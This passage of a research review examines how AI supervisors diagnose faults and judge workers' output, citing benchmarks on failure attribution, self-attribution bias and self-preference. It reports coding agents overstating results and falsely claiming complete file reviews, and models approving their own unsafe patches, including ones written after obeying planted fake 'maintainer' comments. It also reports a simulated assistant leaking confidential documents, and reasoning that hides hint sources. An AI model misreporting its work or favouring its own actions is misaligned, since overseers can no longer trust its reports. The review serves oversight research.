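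### Why the labels do not establish a cause

A failure that is associated with wrong answers may not cause them. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more than the Qwen models and were less accurate than the best of the Qwen models. Neither measure adjusts for which model produced a run, and differences between models alone could create a large difference.

Suppose a weak model anchors in 80 of 100 runs and a strong one in 20 of 100. The weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 40%, whether or not they anchor. The 100 anchored runs then contain 8 correct answers from each model, or 16 in all. The other 100 runs contain 2 from the weak model and 32 from the strong one, or 34 in all. The risk difference is −0.18 and the relative risk is 0.47, so anchoring would pass both thresholds even though it has no effect. Comparing runs of the same model on the same fault would avoid this.

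The label "anchoring" is also misleading. GPT-5 was told to apply it when a model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned a check and dropped it without good reason. A model can do either without giving too much weight to early information, which is what anchoring means. Both behaviors are closer to premature closure, or stopping too soon, so the result is better evidence about that than about anchoring.

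GPT-5 may also have had the benefit of hindsight. Its instructions warned it not to mark a failure solely because a model disagreed with the correct answer, which implies it could see that answer. Zwaan and colleagues found that physicians reported about twice as many biases when a case seemed to have ended in an error. A warning might reduce this effect in a language model, but Riddell and colleagues did not test this.

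Two of the researchers checked 30 of the runs GPT-5 had labelled and reported a kappa of 0.92, whereas Zwaan's physicians agreed barely more often than chance. Explicit rules, such as counting alternatives, probably explain much of the higher agreement. But the researchers were checking existing labels, so the kappa may overstate how often they would have agreed if they had labelled the runs themselves.

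The study used open models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small by current standards. Every case had only one fault, so the study also can't show search satisficing in its usual sense, where a diagnostician finds one fault and misses a second.

### Right answers without complete evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, first released March 2026) tested eleven mostly newer models on 754 faults of 57 types. The researchers caused each fault in a running copy of Online Boutique or of TrainTicket, a larger imitation booking site with 41 services, and saved what twelve diagnostic tools would show. Each model could therefore choose its own checks while investigating the same failure.

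The researchers also specified what evidence would establish each diagnosis. In one case, the web shop's currency service had stopped receiving requests. The system sends requests only to copies of a service that carry certain labels, and here it was looking for a label that the running copies lacked. A complete investigation had to find that requests had no destination ($M_1$). It then had to read both the labels that the system was looking for ($M_2$) and the labels on the copies ($M_3$), or open a configuration file that showed both ($M_4$):

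$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)].$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". An agent that found only $M_1$ and $M_2$ might correctly report mismatched labels without having compared them.

The table gives results for five of the models. A diagnosis counts as correct if it names both the right component and the right type of fault.

| | Online Boutique: correct | Online Boutique: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
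|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases. These were nearly half of its correct diagnoses. Qwen3-14B more often collected all the evidence and still gave the wrong answer, which happened in 21.7% of the Online Boutique cases. Requiring it to run more checks would not have helped in those cases.

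Wang and colleagues read 100 investigations by three models that had ended in a correct diagnosis without complete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault. In the remaining five, it established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not listed.

One agent, for example, saw that requests to the product catalogue had slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and found no relevant errors in the logs. It reported that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. This was correct, as the code contained a three-second pause, but the agent never opened the code, and a network problem can also slow requests down.

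### Was it sensible to stop?

An agent that stops at a revealing error message may be behaving sensibly. It only had to choose a component and a type of fault from lists of possible answers. If a message nearly always goes with one type of fault, another check would rarely change the answer. Engineers who have to repair the system also need to know which setting to change.

Many of GPT-5's investigations probably ended too early. The published figures imply that on Online Boutique it was right in about 90% of the cases where it had complete evidence, but in only 54% of the others. Harder faults could account for part of that gap, since they are more difficult both to investigate and to identify.

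Models also handle some faults much worse than their overall accuracy suggests. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 identified 88% of the faults rated easy, 89% of those rated medium and none of those rated hard. The hard ones were slowdowns in which every service looked healthy and no message pointed to the source. An operator who had tested GPT-5 only on faults that were obvious from the logs would not have discovered this weakness.

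How often a model skips checks also depends on the software that runs it. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 inside Codex, a program for coding agents, the model obtained complete evidence in 81% of the TrainTicket cases, compared with 38% under ReAct. Its accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%.

Other mistakes closely resemble doctors' mistakes. Some agents blamed the component with the most conspicuous symptoms. Others failed to notice that expected evidence was missing, such as the logs of a failed component, a mistake that deliberate reflection is meant to prevent. An agent could also create a false symptom by testing a connection on the wrong port, then treat the resulting error as part of the failure.

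### Finding the worker and the step

*Failure attribution* means identifying which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail. It is harder to score than the tests on websites because the errors usually arise on their own, so someone has to decide the right answer afterwards.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that research on tracing faults in agents usually starts from. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems whose task was to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure.

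They defined the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects what agent $i$ did at step $t$. The error is decisive when

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

A language model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or narrowed it down by binary search. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system with longer logs, no method found the right step more than 8.8% of the time.

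### Results in 2026

Newer models have raised these scores considerably. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods and two newer ones on Who&When, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the five found the exact step in 30% to 36% of failures. The three original methods had not changed, so most of their improvement probably came from the model.

The same five methods scored 3% to 13% on LongRCA Bench, the researchers' set of 1,140 failures. Its runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and the error typically occurs 48 steps before the end. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

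In one of these runs, an error persisted in a way that closely resembles diagnostic momentum. A team of agents was planning a two-night trip. At step 73, the agent responsible for accommodation recorded the price of one night as the price of the whole stay. Later agents planned the trip around that figure and checked the budget several times. One of them corrected a mistake in the cost of food and activities but left the accommodation total unchanged.

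Zhang, Feng and colleagues also designed a method that compares a suspicious step with the earlier instructions that led to it. It found the exact step in 24.1% of failures and came within five steps in 37.4%. It identified the responsible agent in 51.1%, but always choosing the agent most often at fault in that type of task would have been right in 40.3%.

Scores have been much higher on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain. The table compares its results with those of the two Zhang teams. TraceElephant is a set of natural failures, and Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains planted errors.

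| Failures | Origin of the errors | Exact step found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | Natural | 14.2% | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| Who&When, in 2026 | Natural | 36.4% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |
| 126 failures from Who&When | Natural | 37.5% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |
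| Who&When Pro | Planted | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |

Planted errors may be easy to find because planting them can leave marks in the wording or format that have little to do with the mistake itself. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in each step, their model still found 86.8% of the errors. On types of agent system it had not seen in training, the model found 49.0% of the planted errors overall, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

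*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large advantage for a specially trained model. On a dataset with automatically generated labels, the model found the right step in 63.3% of failures, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same design on TraceElephant, it scored only 18.8%. Operators should therefore test a supervisor on natural failures from their own workers before trusting its score on planted ones.

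### When a failure has several causes

People also disagree about where a run went wrong. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students labelled the failures, 294 of which were labelled by more than one student. Pairs of students agreed on the responsible agent 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the two answers were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement was better for TraceElephant. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced that dataset, reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

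Some disagreements about which step caused a failure come from mistakes, but others have no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which two analysts blamed different steps, because one thought the agents should have searched the web first and the other thought that starting with code was acceptable. When three experts labelled 289 runs, they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases about which steps had caused the failure.

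Two errors can also share responsibility for a failure. Suppose one worker enters a wrong price and a second worker, which checks prices, approves it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Under the rule used for Who&When, the first worker is at fault because its error came earlier, but an operator might prefer to fix the checker, which could then catch other wrong prices.

Suppose one worker gets the price wrong, another independently gets the date wrong, and either error is enough to make the run fail. If everything else stays the same, the run still fails when only one error is corrected, so neither error is decisive. The run needs a diagnosis with two faults, like those in Reiter's theory, which a test that accepts only one step can't express.

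This ambiguity lowers the scores of good supervisors. If a failure has two equally defensible causes and the answer key lists one of them, a supervisor that always names a defensible cause will score only 50%. More generally, if people choose cause $j$ with probability $q_j$, two of them will agree with probability

$$\sum_j q_j^2.$$

With two equally popular causes this is 0.50, and with three it is 0.33. The students' 40.3% implies about two and a half equally popular causes per failure. That is probably an overestimate, because some students must have been wrong.

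A score of 24.1% on LongRCA Bench should therefore be compared with a figure closer to 40% than to 100%. That figure may be somewhat above 40%, because two experts settled the students' disagreements and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 failures they reviewed, including some that remained ambiguous.

In and colleagues argue that language models have looked bad at failure attribution mainly because tests accept only one answer. When they asked models for several answers and compared these with the views of all three experts, the models did well.

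Grading against a single answer key is unfair, but ambiguity about the correct answer can't explain all the poor results. Riddell et al. and Wang et al. introduced every fault themselves, so the correct answers were beyond dispute, and the models still missed many of them. Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. In a run of 20 steps, a random guess is right 5% of the time if one step is accepted and 20% of the time if four are.

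A supervisor could instead give a short differential diagnosis. On the 126 failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' model put the labelled step first 37.5% of the time and among its top three 77.8% of the time. Three steps chosen at random would have included it 34.6% of the time. An operator could then replay the run with each candidate corrected, as Canale and Soulis did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) says in its title that such a rerun is necessary. Replay can show which corrections would have saved the run, but if two would have, the operator still has to decide which is better.

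*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping people involved in failure attribution. This is sensible given current scores, but the students' disagreements suggest that one person's verdict should not be final either.

### Evidence from live systems

All these tests used demonstration systems or benchmark tasks. According to Riddell and colleagues, earlier research on AI fault diagnosis often used reports of real incidents, but judged the AI's answers by human ratings or by how closely the wording matched the recorded cause. An answer can match most of that wording and still blame the wrong component.

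Evidence on how well AI models trace faults is more limited than the evidence from medicine's record reviews. Auerbach and colleagues estimated how often hospital diagnoses were wrong and how often the errors did harm, but none of the fault-finding studies described here estimates either figure for a supervisor working on live incidents.

Models could easily perform worse in live systems than in the tests. Wang and colleagues point out that real incidents may involve several faults at once, delayed effects, and missing or contradictory evidence. Real incidents also don't come with a list of possible answers. But many real faults may be routine and obvious from the logs, and models already diagnose faults of that kind fairly well.

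An operator could find out by copying the hospital reviews. It would take a random sample of the supervisor's past diagnoses, including ones nobody had questioned, and have two engineers independently diagnose each incident, using only the evidence available at the time and without seeing the supervisor's answer.

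## Models judging their own actions and relying on a worker's account

Supervising a worker takes the least compute when the worker checks itself. When a coding agent finishes a patch, the operator can ask it in the same conversation whether the patch is safe, and the model does not have to process the whole transcript again. Operators who set up a separate supervisor often use the same model, and often let it read the worker's explanation first. These practices make the supervisor less independent, much as a second radiologist becomes less independent after reading the first one's report.

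### The same patch in two conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own actions. The bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the *fresh context* condition, the action is part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the *previous-turn* condition, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the *same-turn* condition, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

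In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. They then scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the patch appeared | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
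|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 comparisons in a fresh context, but in 8 to 11 of 100 when the patch was presented as its own. Its ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a supervisor needs to catch.

In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues used code containing fake comments from "maintainers" that asked for something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every patch was unsafe. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches appeared as their own work. In a simulation where an AI assistant leaks confidential documents by e-mail, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Reversals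 in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

### Wording, reasoning and stored examples

Telling models that they had written a patch had very little effect on how they rated it. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written an insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A model that usually writes good code might reasonably trust its own patches more, but then being told it was the author should have raised its ratings too. The experiment doesn't show whether the words "another model wrote this" would remove the bias inside the original conversation. Moving the action to a new conversation is safer, because the models did well there.

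More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code. This result comes from only one model and one task, but Feng and colleagues' medical cases also showed that extra reasoning can make a model's judgement worse.

The last column of the table shows how an operator could miss the problem. Developers usually test a supervisor on a stored set of examples written by other models or people. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's patches almost perfectly even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. An operator who ran only that test would conclude that the previous-turn format is safe.

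The comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so Claude Sonnet 4 might just be less prone to the bias. However, Khullar and colleagues also had many models rate one another's patches, and ratings rose mainly when the author and the judge were the same model. The pattern has exceptions. Some bias remained on stored computer-use scenarios, and on stored essays, seven of the ten models judged the text more harshly when it was presented as their own. An operator should therefore test a supervisor on actions it has just produced, in the format it will use in practice.

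All these conversations were short, so the study doesn't show how strong the bias is after hundreds of steps or after an agent has replaced its history with a summary.

### Preferring one's own answers

Even in a fresh context, a model may still favour its own output over other models' when nothing identifies the author, a tendency called *self-preference*. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

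A model that ranks its own answer first may be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}.$$

Bias here is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average, so an answer that its own model places second and the others place fourth has a bias of +2. The average bias was +1.22, and all eight models favoured their own answers, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only +0.97 because the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09, so recognising a name is not the cause.

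Having another model from the same developer do the judging may not help much. The eight models came in pairs from four developers, and each pair ranked the pair's answers 1.27 positions higher than the other developers' models did. Combined with the figure of 1.22, this implies that, compared with judges from other developers, a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 positions higher and those of the other model in its pair about 1.2 positions higher.

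Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges favour answers with a familiar style, format or way of reasoning. Shared beliefs could also produce this preference, since a model that rates a drug as safe will recommend it and then approve of the recommendation. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgements, so it is unclear how often the favoured answers were wrong. Shared beliefs would be a worse problem for a supervisor than shared style, and the obvious precaution is to choose a supervisor from a different developer.

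### Leaving one's own errors uncorrected

Self-attribution bias and self-preference affect judgements that someone has asked for. A model can also fail to correct its own mistake as it carries on working. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Tsui measured the difference as

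$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of answers corrected when the error is the model's own}}{\text{share corrected when it is the user's}}.$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Because the errors were identical in both cases, the models must often have had the information needed to fix the ones they left uncorrected. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which seldom show a model correcting itself. Training on about 5,300 examples of correction reduced it by 76%.

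The inserted errors make the remedy look more effective than it would be in practice. When Tsui took mistakes models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to recognise most of the others. A fresh context can help a supervisor use what it knows, but it can't supply knowledge that both the supervisor and the worker lack.

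### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Share of reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
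| A second time, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines the two columns, the fresh review of the work alone clearly beat a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in that session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). In the first version of the paper, Song reported that lead as significant, but later withdrew one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them.

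Song planted the errors after the model had finished writing, so the reviewer in the original session was looking for mistakes it had not made. Self-attribution bias is usually weaker in that situation, which may explain the apparent conflict with Khullar and colleagues' results. A fresh session is worth using simply because it takes little effort, though the reviewer in the fresh session still missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors.

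### How far to trust the worker's report

A supervisor in a fresh context still has to decide what to read. The worker's report is quick to read, but it often contains claims that the record doesn't support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

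They studied 339 of these claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. About 8% credited real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. In one, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version. In 7%, agents presented a guess about a cause as a fact. Users may overlook many claims of this kind, because a wrong explanation is harder to notice than a program that still crashes.

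One of the explanations shows diagnostic momentum within a single task. A program was playing no sound, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that this component produced silence, though no test, then or later, isolated it from the other components.

Agents also misreport how much they have read, and an agent reviewing files does much the same job as a supervisor. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review tasks such as a security audit, with files that fitted easily within each model's limits. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not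 mention the gap.

Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every complete run also ended with that claim, it would be true only 47% of the time. The false claims hid real failures, because agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. An operator can check coverage from the tool calls without asking any model.

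Checking claims about results takes more judgement. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. A version that checked each claim against the record, guided by a list of common discrepancies, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers both wrote the list and labelled the reports, so some of the advantage may come from matching their own definitions.

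### When the supervisor reads the reasoning first

A worker's explanation also contains an argument, which may persuade a supervisor even when the conclusion is wrong. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. The judges saw each answer either alone or with the reasoning behind it. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

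| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B: alone → with reasoning | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: alone → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

A weak model's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 find mistakes. A stronger model's reasoning misled all three judges. Stronger workers may therefore be harder to supervise through their own explanations, even if they make fewer mistakes.

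On easy mathematics problems, reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning raised GPT-4o's agreement with the true result from 66% to 95%. GPT-4o accepted nearly all the answers, and 95.6% of them were right, so the increase is weak evidence that it could judge them well. An operator who tests a supervisor mainly on successful runs could mistake a credulous supervisor for a skilled one.

Smooth writing helped persuade the judges. When Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant but true sentences, such as the boiling point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. The same sentences lowered it only to 39% when placed at the end. It is hard to see why their position should matter so much, even if odd sentences might reasonably make a judge suspicious.

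Judging in a new conversation may help little if the operator pastes the worker's reasoning into it. Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them, 62% as a separate judge that saw the reasoning, and 54% as a separate judge that saw only the answers. The next larger model in the series showed the same pattern, but the largest did not.

These judges had to answer immediately, without using tools or reasoning first, and newer models have surpassed all of them. A supervisor that can open files could resist a persuasive argument by checking them.

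### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also leave out what led the model to its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged such hints in 93% of its private reasoning but in none of its answers. Two other models did so in about 98% of their reasoning and in 3% to 5% of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but they suggest that a supervisor should see the worker's full reasoning at some point, since the final report may omit the source of an idea.

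*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it was given, and that searching for mentions of the hint can mislead, since a model may mention one that did not influence it. A hint might make a model consider an option that it then accepts for the reasons it gives. But a supervisor needs to know both where a hypothesis came from and whether the argument for it is sincere.

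Workers can also obscure where an idea came from. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading advice, and the agents often restated it as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think". They used such first-person phrasing more than twice as often when the advice was present. A supervisor that reads both the user's request and the worker's report could count one person's guess as two independent opinions.

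### A patient who suggests a diagnosis

A worker that blames its failure on a changed date format is suggesting a diagnosis, like a patient who says "I think it's my heart". The Spanish experiment discussed in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* found that such suggestions from patients influence physicians. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, all six language models tested became markedly less accurate when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way, whereas an ordinary conversation changed their accuracy by at most six percentage points.

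Doctors should still consider what patients think. *Seasonal influenza among children diagnosed by their guardians*, a small Japanese pilot study, suggests that a parent's diagnosis can help a doctor recognise a physical illness. The parent has usually watched the child for longer than the doctor has.

The comparison fails partly because patients tend to sound unsure. According to *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, patients often suggest a diagnosis tentatively, play down their knowledge or describe a serious illness as unlikely. The doctor can tell from this that the suggestion is a guess. A worker's report may contain no such signs of doubt. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent announced "Done" and another "All clean", although the records supported neither claim.

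A patient can also describe pain that appears in no chart, and a doctor who puts off listening may miss it. A worker's trace already records most of what it did, so a supervisor loses much less by waiting to read its explanation. The supervisor could first list its own explanations from the actions and tool results, then add the worker's explanation as another hypothesis to check. None of these experiments tested that order directly, but Tu and colleagues' results suggest that reading the worker's argument first is risky, especially when the worker is a strong model.

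## Tests of safeguards for AI diagnosticians and supervisors

An operator can test a safeguard for an AI supervisor by giving the same model the same case with and without the safeguard. Many published comparisons also change something else. The version with the safeguard may use a stronger model, work for longer or see more evidence, and any of these could improve a diagnosis on its own. The effect of a simple safeguard, such as a fresh context or an instruction to withhold judgement, is fairly easy to isolate, but it is harder to do this for more elaborate ones, such as a panel of AI doctors who argue with one another.

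### A panel with a challenger

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. A third, the challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth questions expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's output for consistency. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

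Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. A second model held the full file and revealed a finding only on request. If the published case lacked a requested result, the second model invented a plausible one, because "not available" would have hinted that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. For comparison, Nori and colleagues also ran the same models alone, with a short prompt to ask questions and order tests until they could reach a diagnosis. The table shows results for o3, an OpenAI model, and for 21 physicians who attempted only the 56 newest cases.

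| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit was that it reached similar accuracy while spending 40% less on tests. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several developers, and weaker models gained more.

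This comparison keeps the model the same, but the panel also had longer instructions, an explicit list of probabilities and a reason to save money. Combining several panels did raise o3's accuracy significantly, but combining several ordinary o3 runs in the same way might have too.

o3 also marked the answers, so it may have been too generous to its own. Physicians checked 112 of its marks and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. This bias therefore probably doesn't explain the results.

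### Did the challenger help?

Nori and colleagues compared five variants of the system, which differ in whether the panel can ask questions, order tests or exceed a budget. All five include the challenger, so the comparison can't show how much that role contributes. The evidence that the challenger helps comes from reading cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for disconfirming evidence, while o3 alone "seemed to anchor on initial impressions". Physicians who know how a case ended find more biases in it, and the same could be true of researchers reading transcripts.

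In the case they describe in most detail, a different role led the panel to the diagnosis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In the panel, the role that lists hypotheses raised the possibility of poisoning in the first round. The panel then asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, spending $795 in total.

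A challenger can also talk a panel out of a correct diagnosis. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the leading diagnosis is right, $f$ the share of wrong diagnoses that the challenger corrects, and $b$ the share of right ones that it overturns. The challenger changes accuracy by

$$f(1-a) - ba.$$

If the leading diagnosis is right half the time, the challenger helps whenever $f$ is larger than $b$. If it is right 90% of the time, $f$ must be more than nine times $b$. A challenger that helps a weak model could therefore harm a strong one.

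An operator could measure $f$ and $b$ by comparing the panel with one in which another ordinary member replaces the challenger, using faults with known causes. The replacement keeps the amount of discussion the same.

### The 2026 results

In October 2026, Microsoft published newer results for MAI-DxO in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The emergency cases matter because the 2025 test used only cases chosen for their difficulty, and a system tuned to those might have done badly on everyday ones.

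A comparison with physicians changes both the diagnostician and the method, so it does not show whether the panel helped. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, says the panel added to it, and names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the best performers. Yesil's *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) also attributes most of the improvement to the models. An operator choosing between a better model and a more elaborate panel should probably try the better model first.

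The physicians were also at a disadvantage because the study included no specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients. Yesil reports that trials are under way at the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

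### Stating a cause and testing its predictions

A supervisor can do a challenger's job itself by stating a suspected cause, working out what else would then have to be true, and checking. The check is worth running mainly because it could prove the supervisor wrong. Suppose a worker's tests fail, and the supervisor suspects a changed date format. If that is right, tests that involve no dates should still pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance they pass is 0.95 if the date format is to blame and 0.30 if a database outage is. If they pass, the odds of the date format relative to the outage are multiplied by about three, and if they fail, those odds are divided by 14.

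*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to failed agent runs. A language model infers a cause, proposes a corrected action and predicts how the run would have gone with that action. Jiang and colleagues group it with other methods that prompt a model to consider what would have happened otherwise.

An imagined prediction is a weak test because the same model makes both the diagnosis and the prediction. If the model wrongly blames the date format, it will probably also predict that correcting the format would have saved the run. Only a log, a file or an actual rerun can show that the prediction is wrong.

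Checking claims against a record seems to help. In Yang and colleagues' study, it made GPT-6 Astra much better at finding unfaithful claims, although a list of common discrepancies may explain part of the improvement.

Developers can also train a model on the results of earlier tests. AgentTracer was trained on runs in which its developers had replayed steps with changes or planted faults. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, it identified the right step in 22.4% of failures. Three simple prompting methods scored between 18.2% and 22.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer general model, scored 32.7%. Training on past replays does not seem to be a good substitute for running a new one, although the systems compared also had different underlying models.

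Specialised training may be more useful for suggesting candidates. Duan and colleagues found that Jiang and colleagues' trained model performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of failure. But when Jiang and colleagues combined it with language models on data unlike its training set, the language models' accuracy rose by at least 8.7 percentage points for identifying the agent at fault and 12.5 for identifying the step.

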